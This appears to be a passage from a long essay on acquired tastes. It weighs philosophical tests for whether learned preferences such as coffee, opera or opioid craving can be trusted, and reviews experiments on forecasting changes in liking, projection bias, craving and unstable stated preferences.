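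The key lets us check the tasters without relying on anyone's palate, but it proves only that they perceived something real. It doesn't prove that a hint of leather makes wine worse, or that someone with an excellent palate isn't drinking too much.

Hume also thought that practice exposes bad work, because florid and superficial beauty pleases at first and then palls. That may sometimes be true, but people can also tire of something without finding any fault in it, as the children did who went off one colour of Smarties. A writer for the blog Aesthetics for Birds saw Antonioni's *Blow-up* two or three times a week as a teenager, knew the dialogue by heart, and now considers it Antonioni's worst film. The writer may have learned to see its faults, or perhaps anyone would tire of a film after that many viewings. Hume allowed that some changes in preference involve no error. A man may prefer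 Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no standard that could rank those preferences.

Mill applied the same idea to pleasures in general. In *Utilitarianism* he wrote that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer, apart from any sense of moral obligation. This test excludes the fool who prefers his own life to Socrates's, because he knows only his own. Where the qualified judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought nobody else could judge, just as only people who have felt two pains can say which is sharper.

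Smokers are a problem for the test of trusting people who have tried both options. Every smoker was once a non-smoker, and many choose to carry on, but smoking has changed what it is like for them to go without. Mill considered a similar objection about people who are keen on everything noble when young and sink into indolence and selfishness later. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they gave themselves up to the lower ones. He called that capacity "a very tender plant" and wrote that in most young people it soon dies if their work and company give it no exercise.

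This reply handles the smoker rather well. A man in withdrawal can't enjoy an afternoon without cigarettes, so he isn't a fair judge of one. But Mill could use the same reply to dismiss anyone who disagreed with him. If preferring the lower pleasure proved that someone had lost the capacity for the higher, no one's preference could ever count against Mill's view. He needs a separate check. For tobacco, the obvious check is to wait until the withdrawal has passed. For poetry, we could test whether a man still notices what a good line does, much as the key on a leather thong in Hume's wine barrel confirmed that a taster had detected leather. But the man might notice everything and still not enjoy it, and then it is hard to say whether he has lost a capacity or reached a judgement.

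People can also lose the capacity to enjoy lower pleasures. Mill required judges who are equally able to enjoy both kinds of pleasure, and a scholar who has spent forty years in libraries may fail this test because they can no longer enjoy a singalong in a pub.

Mill's judges also may not be reporting on pleasure. Mill attributed their refusal to become contented fools mostly to a sense of dignity. Hauskeller argues in *No Philosophy for Swine* that Mill can't show a human life to be nobler than an animal's without implicitly assuming that something besides pleasure has value. If he is right, the judges' preference may still be evidence of value, but it doesn't measure enjoyment.

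### Exposure to the facts

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed a test that doesn't require a qualified judge. A person who desires something for its own sake considers the relevant facts repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Brandt called this *cognitive psychotherapy*. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt ruled out evaluative language, rewards, punishments, relaxation techniques and the prestige of the therapist, because any of these could bring in someone else's values. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not.

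This test is stronger than asking whether a smoker has read the health warning, because it requires him to picture the consequences vividly. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter in a book on the philosophy of rationality, describes a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away to worry him. If picturing that future properly would extinguish his present desire to smoke, the desire seems to have depended on not thinking about it.

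Brandt accepted that some likings, learned early and firmly enough, resist every attempt to change them, and that they are rational by his definition. Sennett objects that a man who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger would pass Brandt's test, and so would an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. This is a serious fault in a test for acquired preferences, because the most tenacious habits are the most likely to pass.

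Sennett mentions a possible repair, which would count desires as irrational if the treatment weakens them, rational if the facts create or strengthen them, and neither if they don't respond at all. The alcoholic's craving would at least no longer count as rational. But a mother's love for her child might not respond to facts either, so the "neither" category may include some of the best attachments people have as well as some of the worst.

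A desire could also fade for the wrong reason. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt fails to distinguish conditioning from reasoning, and that his method really separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. Suppose a man pictures a diseased lung every time he thinks of his pipe. The pipe may start to disgust him merely because he keeps thinking of it and the lung together, as honey disgusted Locke's man. The same picture might put him off coffee if he saw it with every cup. Brandt would exclude the picture in that case as irrelevant to coffee, but it would cause the aversion in the same way.

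In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has a job offer from Los Angeles and should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman's best-known objection is that there may be no single answer, because the same facts can be made vivid in different ways, which can affect a person's preferences differently. A close-up film of an operation might put a patient off it, while a chart of survival rates might make her want it. Both are accurate, and it isn't obvious which is the "ideally vivid" one.

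Other philosophers have asked what a fully informed version of you would want. Peter Railton asks instead what that informed self would want *you* to want in your actual, less informed position. Murphy (1999) notes that Railton's is the only one of the main versions of this test that works this way. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk because milk is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

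Rosati (1995) calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and raises two objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. One is that you may have no reason to care what the advisor wants. For example, someone who freely tells her friends about their faults may lack the empathy to see how uncomfortable she makes them. Her advisor needs that empathy to know all the facts, so the advisor will care about things she doesn't. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover would like her to.

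This objection matters a great deal for acquired tastes. An advisor who fully understands what opera is like for people who love it has presumably come to love it herself, so her recommendation may show only that the training leads people to love opera.

Rosati also doubts that anyone could be such an advisor. You can try both liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. But it takes a different sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others than to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. To fully appreciate both, an advisor would have to change so completely that she would have no settled character left to prefer either.

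Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown the advisor to be impossible, and that the problem is smaller if "full information" means only what the person herself is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) answers the worry about authority by counting a person's ideals of who to become among her existing motives, so the advisor has to take them into account. Norlin's limit seems sensible for milk or coffee, but it is less helpful for opera, where the dispute is about what someone could become capable of appreciating.

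### Being glad to have the preference

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by some other desire, while the willing addict is happy to be moved by the craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not about what is good for people, but his distinction suggests an obvious candidate test, by which an acquired preference would be trustworthy if the person wants to have it.

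This explains a difference that the strength of a desire can't. A smoker who has tried to quit nine times and a man who looks forward to the opera season may want their next cigarette and their next *Tosca* equally badly. But the smoker wishes he didn't have his desire. Patients who sought treatment for their drinking in the semaglutide trial presumably felt much the same way about their desire to drink.

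However, a wish about one's desires is itself a wish, and it has a history too. Gary Watson asked in 1975 why such a wish should have any special authority. If it needs backing from a still higher wish, the series has no obvious end. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself so decisively that no further question arises for her. That may be true, but her decisiveness could come from the same advertising, parents or friends as the desire did. Parfit's test had the same weakness when applied to the contented addict.

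A person's rejection of her own preference is probably better evidence than her endorsement of it. People usually grow somewhat attached to their habits, so if she has had a preference for years and still wishes she hadn't, that wish probably comes from something other than the habit. The same argument applied to the habit-forming drinks, where dislike was better evidence than liking. Rejection isn't conclusive, though, since the man with the severe religious upbringing also wishes he didn't enjoy innocent pleasures.

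### How the preference came about

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe *adaptive preferences*, in which people stop wanting what they can't have through a process they neither choose nor notice. The fox may be right about the grapes, but he would have called them sour however they tasted, so his opinion is no evidence of their taste.

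Elster suggested that if a woman wants to do something and is free to do it or not, a lack of options can't have produced that want. He also thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when a person's options change. A man who prefers the village while he is stuck there, prefers the city once he moves, and prefers the village again when he has to go back is probably adapting each time. If he had learned from living in both, his preference for the city should last after he goes back.

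Elster did not object to people deliberately changing their desires, as the Stoics recommended, and called this *character planning*. Luc Bovens argued in 1992 that the difference between character planning and sour grapes lies partly in how well the new preference fits with the rest of what someone thinks. The fox still thinks good grapes are sweet and ripe, and has only lowered his opinion of one bunch. A man who can't afford to travel might take up gardening instead. His new preference has reasons behind it if he comes to care about soil and seasons and can explain what he enjoys in them, but it resembles the fox's if he merely declares that Venice is overrated.

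People who set out to acquire a taste can be mistaken about whether they have acquired it. In *Acquired Taste* (2007), Kevin Melchionne argues that an acquired taste is one that people form intentionally, unlike a taste they discover they have. Since they want to like the thing, they have a motive for believing that they already do. *Acquired Taste* describes how learners often have to act as if they had the taste before they have it, and how someone may believe she appreciates contemporary art when she only wants to seem sophisticated. Her own report won't necessarily settle the matter. In *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, Melchionne argues that people are unreliable about their own taste because they find it hard to grasp their aesthetic experience. Whether she goes to galleries when nobody will hear about it would be better evidence.

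Some people feel that making yourself like something betrays who you are. Arielli (2016) compares this feeling to our reaction to Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, whose conditioning makes him reject the Beethoven he loves. But Arielli warns against treating a "true self" with fixed, genuine tastes as the standard, because biology, education and personal history have shaped those tastes too. Alex also differs from someone who buys a season ticket to acquire a taste, because his captors chose his new tastes for him. As Arielli points out in *A Taste for Habits*, people who change their own tastes do it gradually. They also have to step back and assess what they like now, which gives them chances to stop.

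Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on. A short man who loses interest in basketball and takes up climbing has adapted to his options, and it would be odd to call him deceived. Bruckner separates good cases from bad by the person's own appraisal of the preference. This test is plausible for the climber, but it brings back the difficulty about endorsement, since someone who has adapted thoroughly enough will approve of having done so.

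Elizabeth Barnes raised a different problem the same year, in a paper on disability. Many disabled people say they are content and wouldn't take a cure. Other people often discount this as adaptation to a bad situation, but they don't discount the contentment of people who have got used to being tall or being a parent. They call a preference "adaptive" only when they have already decided that the situation is bad, so they can't use the label to show that it is bad.

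I think Barnes's point survives even if some contentment really is sour grapes, but it has a limit.

It removes one reason for ignoring what people say about their own lives, but it doesn't make everything they say correct. Other evidence can still be relevant, such as the views of people who became disabled as adults and have lived both with and without a disability.

### Deciding before you can know

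Someone deciding whether to acquire a taste has no preference yet to examine. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made by imagining how each outcome would feel. You can't know what durian, a pungent South-East Asian fruit, tastes like until you try it. Deciding whether to become a parent is harder still, because parenthood also changes what you care about, so you would be judging a future life by preferences you won't have when you live it.

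Paul suggested that in such cases you can choose according to whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become. This seems reasonable for durian, but a curious person could use the same reasoning to justify trying heroin. Paul allows that you don't always need experience to judge an outcome, since nobody has to be eaten by a shark to know that it is bad. Heroin's known harms can therefore rule it out, but known harms don't settle whether to acquire most new tastes.

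In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard thinks that learners have more to go on than curiosity. Her examples include a student who takes a music class in order to appreciate music she can't yet enjoy. A good mark wouldn't satisfy her. She has an inkling that the music has something worth hearing, and she knows that she doesn't yet grasp it well. Callard calls this kind of reason *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a fuller reason she will have if she succeeds.

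Someone can rationally set out to acquire a taste before she values its object, as a music student does when she expects to appreciate the pieces later. But a recruit to a cult may also believe that he will understand everything later. To tell the two cases apart, it helps to ask whether the learner could find out that she was wrong. The music student may notice more in each piece as she goes, and if she doesn't, she can drop the class. A cult usually treats the recruit's doubts as proof that he needs more instruction.

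### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four invented people. One woman started drinking coffee before her exams and now drinks it every day. A man became dependent on opioid painkillers after an operation and wishes he could stop. Another man disliked opera, trained himself for two years, and now loves it. Another woman's family took her out of school at eleven. She minded very much at first, then gave up hope, and at thirty says she is content and wouldn't go back.

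| | Experience | Facts | Endorsement | Process | Reason beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily coffee | Pass, after a long enough break | Probable pass | Pass | Mostly pass | Partial |
| Opioid dependence | Judges disagree | Possible pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Trained love of opera | Pass | Pass | Pass | Depends on motive | Pass |
| Contentment without schooling | Can't apply | Unclear | Pass | Fail | Fail |

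Coffee causes little disagreement. The woman has to give it up for some weeks before she compares life with and without it, or she will be comparing coffee with withdrawal. She was free to drink something else, so her preference meets Elster's condition, though she came to like coffee partly because of the caffeine. She started drinking it to stay awake, which justified drinking coffee but not coming to love it. That hardly matters when the habit has so few drawbacks for her.

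Surprisingly, the opioid craving may pass the facts test. Brandt's test measures only whether a desire responds to information, and this man's craving may not. He already knows the risks and wishes the craving would go, so there is no reason to count its persistence in its favour. Experienced judges disagree partly because current users may be comparing the drug with withdrawal, and partly because people who quit are more likely to be those who wanted to. There is good reason not to rely on endorsement alone, because if he were a willing addict, his craving would pass that test even though the drug's effect on him would be the same.

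How well the opera lover does on these tests depends on why he started listening. He does well on all of them if he wanted to hear what other people heard, but if he wanted to impress his employer, he had a motive for fooling himself, which makes his own endorsement less convincing. His pleasure may still be genuine. *Acquired Taste* mentions the view that someone who really comes to enjoy a thing has a genuine aesthetic experience, even if the taste is unstable. If he still plays the recordings at home after changing jobs, his original motive no longer matters much.

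The woman who left school is the hardest case. She can't compare life with and without more schooling, because she has only lived without it. She endorses her contentment, but she would probably have come to feel content whether or not schooling would have been good for her, because the alternative was to stay miserable about missing it. Elster would therefore distrust her contentment, and the economist Amartya Sen has long warned that deprived people often limit their desires to what seems possible. Barnes's objection applies to anyone who distrusts her contentment merely because they are sure that school is good. It would be better to ask people who learned to read as adults, because they have lived both with and without reading.

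Her statement also covers two different questions. At thirty, with a business and three children, she may be right that going back to school wouldn't suit her. Losing school at eleven could still have been bad for her, and her contentment now is very weak evidence about whether it was.

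## How well people predict what they will come to like

The student who takes a music class is predicting that she will enjoy the pieces later. A fifteen-year-old who smokes his first cigarette is also making a prediction, probably without thinking about it, about how he will feel about smoking in five years. Becker and Murphy assumed that people make such predictions well. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, agree that forming a habit is not irrational if people can predict without bias how it will change their tastes. Psychologists can test this by asking people what they will like and checking later whether they were right.

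### A week of yogurt

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people how their liking for a food or piece of music would change if they ate or heard it every day for a week, and then had them do so. They used ice cream in a pilot study, plain yogurt in the main study and short pieces of music in both. People most often predicted that their liking would fall, even for things they went on to like more or dislike less.

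*Wouldn't It Be Nice?* (Loewenstein and Schkade, 1997) reports that the ice cream eaters correctly expected to enjoy the ice cream less. The yogurt eaters also expected to enjoy the yogurt less, but they generally came to like it more, or at least to mind it less.

Kahneman and Snell found little or no correlation between the changes in liking people predicted and the changes they experienced. So, whether or not people were right on average, their predictions were little or no guide to who would go off the yogurt fastest and who would get used to it. People differed a good deal in how far their liking moved and even in which direction, so the weak correlation wasn't due to everyone reacting alike.

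Tastes were also fairly stable, however, which makes the missing correlation slightly weaker evidence that people forecast badly. When real changes are small, much of the measured change is noise, which nobody can forecast. If half the variation in both the forecasts and the measured changes were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only 0.2. But Loewenstein and Schkade point out that people may later repeat their forecast to avoid the effort of introspection. That would have raised the correlation, and it was still close to zero.

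*Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006), by Paul Rozin and colleagues, tested whether people get better with age at predicting what they will come to like. The researchers gave 20 undergraduates and 20 of their parents two unfamiliar foods and two unfamiliar body products to use for eight days. On the first day, everyone rated each product and predicted their rating after a week of use. Both generations underestimated how much their liking would change, and the parents predicted no better than the students despite having 20 to 39 more years of experience with their own tastes. Rozin says in *Time management* (2009) that he had expected the parents to do better. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a small advantage. People who predicted well for one product did not predict well for the others, so there is no sign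 that some people are generally better at it.

### Why people expect to get bored

Researchers have also used questionnaires to find out which principles of learning consumers believe in. Respondents gave answers consistent with conditioning and expected to adapt to many different things. But they probably did not believe in mere exposure or in the rebound that the opponent-process model predicts.

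Someone who believes in adaptation but not in mere exposure will correctly expect the pleasure of ice cream to fade. But this doesn't fully explain the mistake about yogurt, because someone who dislikes yogurt and believes in adaptation should expect the dislike to fade too. Perhaps people think of boredom when they imagine eating the same thing every day, and forget that they can also get used to something they dislike.

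Other evidence suggests that people overestimate how bored they will get with repetition. In an experiment that Loewenstein and Schkade describe, students picked a snack for each of three class meetings. Those who picked all three on the first day chose much more variety than those who picked each snack on the day they would eat it. In a later version, students who had chosen in advance regretted planning to switch snacks. *Is variety the spice of life?* gives the example of a shopper who adds some vanilla yogurt to her usual strawberry and finds the vanilla left over at the end of the week. In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) had people visit a museum exhibit, watch a film or play a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again and enjoyed it more than the first group had predicted.

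People already liked these snacks and films, so the results may not apply to a first mouthful of coffee. If they do, many people probably give up on new tastes too early. That mistake would be hard to notice, because a woman who stops after one cup never learns whether she would have liked the tenth.

### Attachment to a mug

Loewenstein and Adler studied a change in preference that happens within minutes. People tend to want more money to part with an object they own than they would have given up to get it. Economists call this the *endowment effect*. In the first experiment, about half the students in each of several classes imagined that they owned a mug on display. On a form with 40 lines, they marked whether they would keep the mug or trade it for sums from 25 cents to $10. Then all the students got a mug and filled in the form for real.

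Students at Carnegie Mellon predicted that, if they owned a particular mug, they would sell it for $3.73 on average. Once they had the mug, they wanted $5.40. Classmates who had made no prediction wanted $6.46, so writing down a low price may have lowered the first group's later price a little, though the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Evening students at the University of Pittsburgh, who got a different mug, predicted $3.27 and then wanted $4.56.

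Nobody in that experiment had any incentive to forecast accurately. In the second, 53 executives at Northwestern University set a selling price knowing that it would apply if they won a mug on a coin toss. They asked for $4.16. In a separate group, people who already had the mug wanted $5.96, while people who were choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $4.05. Loewenstein and Adler measured the error as

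β = (s − s′) ÷ (s − c)

where *s* is the owners' selling price, *s′* is the predicted one and *c* is the value to people without a mug. Here β is 1.80 ÷ 1.91, or 0.94, on a scale where 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 means that people make no allowance for ownership at all. A habit of haggling can't easily explain this, because the executives were also naming a price at which they would sell.

Still, the price an owner asks for an object does not measure how much the owner enjoys it. Loewenstein and Adler mention an unpublished experiment in which people who had received an object ranked it no higher among other objects than before, but were reluctant to swap it. People may therefore have failed to foresee something closer to Kames's pain of want than to liking the object more.

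The same experiment suggests why they don't learn. An owner notices his attachment only when someone threatens to take the object away, which seldom happens just after he gets it. Loewenstein and Adler add that people tend to misremember their past attitudes as similar to their present ones, so a man who has grown fond of something may think he always was. By contrast, Loewenstein and Schkade cite a study of people with chronic headaches, who predicted the pain of their next headache fairly well and corrected their expectations when they were wrong. They could check their predictions with every headache, whereas most people learn to like coffee only once and so have no later chance to correct a wrong prediction about it.

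### Hungry and full

People's forecasts of how much they will want food are biased towards how hungry they are now, even though they know from long experience that hunger comes and goes. In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, Fisher and Rangel controlled how hungry people were both when they bid on snacks and when they ate them. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. The errors came from how people judged the food's taste, not its healthiness.

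Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in a week, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The employees chose between fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. The table gives the share who picked something unhealthy.

| | For a hungry time | For just after lunch |
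|---|---|---|
| Chosen while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chosen just after lunch | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, use this experiment to support a simple formula:

predicted liking = (1 − α) × liking in the future state + α × liking in the present state

An α of 0 means a perfect forecast, and an α of 1 means the person assumes that she will always feel as she does now. In the table, the figure was 78 per cent for people who were hungry both when choosing and when eating, and 26 per cent for people who did both after lunch, a gap of 52 percentage points. With perfect forecasts, people choosing after lunch for a hungry afternoon would also have been at 78 per cent. They were at 56, short by 22 of the 52 points, so α is roughly 0.4. Hungry people choosing for after lunch were at 42 per cent, 16 points above the 26 that perfect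 forecasts would have given, so their α is roughly 0.3. These values are only a rough guide, because the table gives shares of people rather than amounts of liking.

Loewenstein and colleagues write that virtually all the evidence they know of fits this pattern, in which people foresee the direction of a change but underestimate its size. That claim seems too strong. When α is between 0 and 1, a forecast always lies between present and future liking, but the yogurt eaters predicted that their liking would fall, and it rose. The formula works well for hunger, because everyone knows whether their appetite will grow or shrink. It describes acquired tastes less well, because people may not know whether they will come to like something more or less.

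### Forecasts of craving

High-school smokers, even the lightest ones, tend to be too optimistic about quitting. Loewenstein and Schkade report that only 15 per cent of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day thought they might be smoking in five years, but 43 per cent were still smoking then. These light smokers matter most for the question of starting a habit, because they had hardly begun. They may have misjudged how much they would crave cigarettes, but they could also have misjudged their willpower or how many of their friends would smoke. In 1997 Loewenstein and Schkade knew of no study comparing predicted and actual craving.

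Michael Sayette and colleagues studied 98 smokers in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*. Two groups predicted how much they would value smoking in a second session, when they would be craving a cigarette. One group was craving a cigarette when it made the prediction, and the other was not. Only the group that wasn't craving set the value too low. A third group, included for comparison, made no prediction and attended only a craving session. The University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* points out that most smokers decide to quit when they don't want a cigarette. If so, they decide when they are worst at judging how hard quitting will be.

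*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a similar experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues with 13 people who had given up heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. Over eight weeks, they made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose they would receive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 just after a regular dose and $60 just before one, when they were craving. When they were craving and could have the extra dose immediately, they valued it at $75.

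The difference between $60 and $75 may be ordinary impatience, since only the $60 dose was five days away. Ordinary impatience can't explain the difference between $35 and $60, because the wait was the same, though craving might also have made the patients more impatient. Thirteen people is a very small sample, but the study compared the same patients when they were craving and when they were not, so differences between patients don't distort the comparison.

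A later experiment with methadone patients, *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, makes it less likely that people in withdrawal just spend more freely. Craving was higher a day after a dose than shortly after one. When craving rose, patients bid more for things they associated with their drug use, but not for other things they liked as much.

### Whose forecast should count?

Patients predict how much they will want the drug when they are short of it more accurately if they are already craving it. Craving patients offered $60 for a later dose, close to the $75 they offered for an immediate one, whereas patients who were not craving offered only $35 for a later dose. A doctor who wants to know how hard a missed dose will be would therefore do better to ask patients who are due for one.

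Averaging the $35 and $60 forecasts gives $47.50, which is further from the actual $75 than the $60 forecast was. Averaging improves forecasts when some are too high and others too low, but both of these were too low.

Averaging the forecasts a patient makes when deprived and when satisfied can work if his future state is uncertain. Suppose a dose is really worth $100 to a man when he is deprived and $20 when he isn't, and his α is 0.5. Asked about a deprived day, he says $100 if he is deprived now and $60 if he isn't. Asked about a satisfied day, he says $60 if he is deprived now and $20 if he isn't. If he will be deprived on half of all days, a dose is worth $60 to him on an average day, which matches the average of his forecasts. But if he will be deprived on only one day in ten, the true figure is $28 and the average forecast is $44. How often he is deprived depends on whether he has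 a habit and how reliably he can satisfy it, so the average can't help him decide whether to start.

A forecast that someone makes while satisfied may also not be a mistake. Eleven of Read and van Leeuwen's participants chose fruit while hungry for a time when they would be hungry again. They were already feeling the desire they had to predict, yet 82 per cent of them switched to an unhealthy snack when the time came. Read and van Leeuwen think that such people knew what they would want and were trying to commit their later selves to something better. A patient who values next week's dose at $35 might be doing the same. If so, he would already know that he will want it at $75. Asking him both what he will want and what he wants himself to do would distinguish a mistaken prediction from a resolution. Sayette's smokers were making predictions, so resolve is a less likely explanation for their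 error.

Read and van Leeuwen hold that the preferences that matter are the ones people will have when they experience the consequences. Childbirth is an example that supports their view. Loewenstein and Schkade cite a study in which most expectant women said they didn't want anaesthesia, then changed their minds in labour, including women who had given birth before. Hardly anyone would refuse a woman in labour anaesthesia because she was calmer when she decided against it.

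Like a woman in labour who wants an anaesthetic, a drug user with a craving is suffering, and a dose would relieve him. But earlier doses helped cause his craving, whereas the anaesthetic didn't cause the labour pain. In the opponent-process example, the regular user would pay more for a dose than a novice would, although she felt worse than the novice both before and during it. If someone deciding whether to start a drug relied on how much a deprived user values it, drugs with worse withdrawal would look more attractive.

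## What stated preferences measure

A person's answer about what she prefers now can mislead, even though the question seems easier than one about what she will like in a year. She may have no preference and answer anyway. She may form a preference on the spot, so that a slightly different question would have produced a different one. Or she may have a settled preference but misreport it, for example by naming a higher price than she would pay.

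### Answers without opinions

Researchers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side as they had two years earlier, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. He guessed that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

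Suppose some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Half the random answerers will give the same answer twice by chance, so 13 matches in 20 would mean that six people have an opinion and 14 don't (6 + 7 = 13).

In general, answers from 1956 predicted people's 1960 answers just as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been changing their minds rather than answering at random, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. The random-answer model almost perfectly fitted the responses to one question, about how far the government, rather than private business, should provide things like housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

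Bad wording could also make answers unstable. Converse checked this by looking at people who had raised a subject themselves earlier in the interview. Their answers to the questions about it were much steadier, so the questions seem to have worked well enough for people who cared.

A steady answer doesn't prove that someone has an opinion, though. If 20 people in 100 have one and the other 80 choose between two answers at random, about 20 of those 80 will give the same answer three times in a row. About half of the roughly 40 people who look consistent will then have no opinion.

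Converse's explanation is still disputed. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, repeated a two-option question a few questions later in the same survey. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent of people changed their answer within minutes. Clearer wording made no significant difference. Jenke and King think most of these people do have preferences, but that people answer partly at random anyway. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate, and asked them to vote in four races. The best policy was to vote for A every time, but 45 per cent of people didn't. Some may have been hedging, or not thinking hard about a hypothetical election.

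The 23 per cent fits both explanations, so it doesn't settle the argument. We would see it if 46 per cent of people answered at random and the rest never wavered. We would also see it if everyone had a preference and gave the matching answer 87 per cent of the time, since the chance of two different answers is then 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 0.23. Asking each person ten times would separate the two explanations, because random answerers would split about five to five, while people who matched their preference 87 per cent of the time would split about nine to one. Jenke and King also mostly asked people to choose between invented candidates, whereas Converse asked about real disputes.

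Almost everyone who drinks coffee every day has a preference about coffee. But if the same people are asked to rate lulo juice against mamey juice, many will probably tick a box just to be helpful, even if they have no preference.

### Preferences that change with the question

Other people care about the answer but give different ones depending on how the question is put. The best-known demonstration is by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

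| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | +386 points |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | +385 points |

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. One student chose the safe bet all three times he saw the pair. But when he had to name his lowest selling price for each bet, he settled on 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot.

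In an interview afterwards, which Lichtenstein and Slovic published, Sarah Lichtenstein showed him how he could lose points this way. He agreed that he would pay her 550 points for the long shot, since he had said it was worth that much. He would then swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and sell the safe bet back to her for 401. He would have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. He admitted that this "ain't so good". But he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet, and a price below 400 for the long shot didn't feel right to him.

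He was not unusual. In the first experiment, with 173 students and imaginary money, 73 per cent put a higher price on the long shot in *every* pair where they had chosen the safer bet, while 83 per cent never made the opposite reversal. People felt as strongly about the choices they went on to contradict as about the others, so they weren't simply indifferent. In another experiment, 11 of 14 students reversed at least once, despite long instructions, several chances to reconsider and real winnings at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same thing in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average.

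Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. A further experiment supports this. People chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the bigger possible loss, but only 34 per cent when it carried the smaller one. The size of the loss didn't affect their prices for the bets. The relative size of the prizes affected the prices but not the choices.

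So we can't say which bet the student really preferred. The exercise with the 149 points shows that he has to revise either his choice or his price, but not which one. He has some preferences that any sensible question would reveal, since he would surely take either bet over a certain loss of 100 points. But answers to different questions can conflict when the options are close and each is better in a different way, which is also when people most want a survey to settle the matter.

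The problem extends beyond one pair of bets. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that measured attitudes to risk vary systematically with the procedure used to measure them.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and settle into stable ones as they gain experience. A man buying his first pushchair notices that some are heavy, but unlike a parent who has pushed a heavy one up a hill, he doesn't know whether the weight makes them sturdy or is merely a nuisance. In their first experiment, 84 students dealt with unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and how many points they earned. Preferences settled fastest among students who had to make hard trade-offs from the start.

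However, in their later experiments, the act of choosing was enough to make preferences more stable, and so was choosing repeatedly. That stability may come partly from people learning what suits them and partly from their sticking to an earlier choice, and a survey can't show how much comes from each.

### Not noticing that your choice has changed

People can also fail to recognise what they have just chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

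People spotted only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26 per cent when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They were no better at spotting swaps between faces that looked quite different. Many went on to justify a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues used the same trick in a Swedish supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams, or smelled two teas, and said which they preferred. The experimenter then asked them to try their favourite again and explain what they liked about it. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so the experimenter could turn it over and serve the other jam or tea. Shoppers detected 33 per cent of the jam swaps and 32 per cent of the tea swaps. These figures include people who said only that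 the jam seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, fewer than half of the shoppers detected it.

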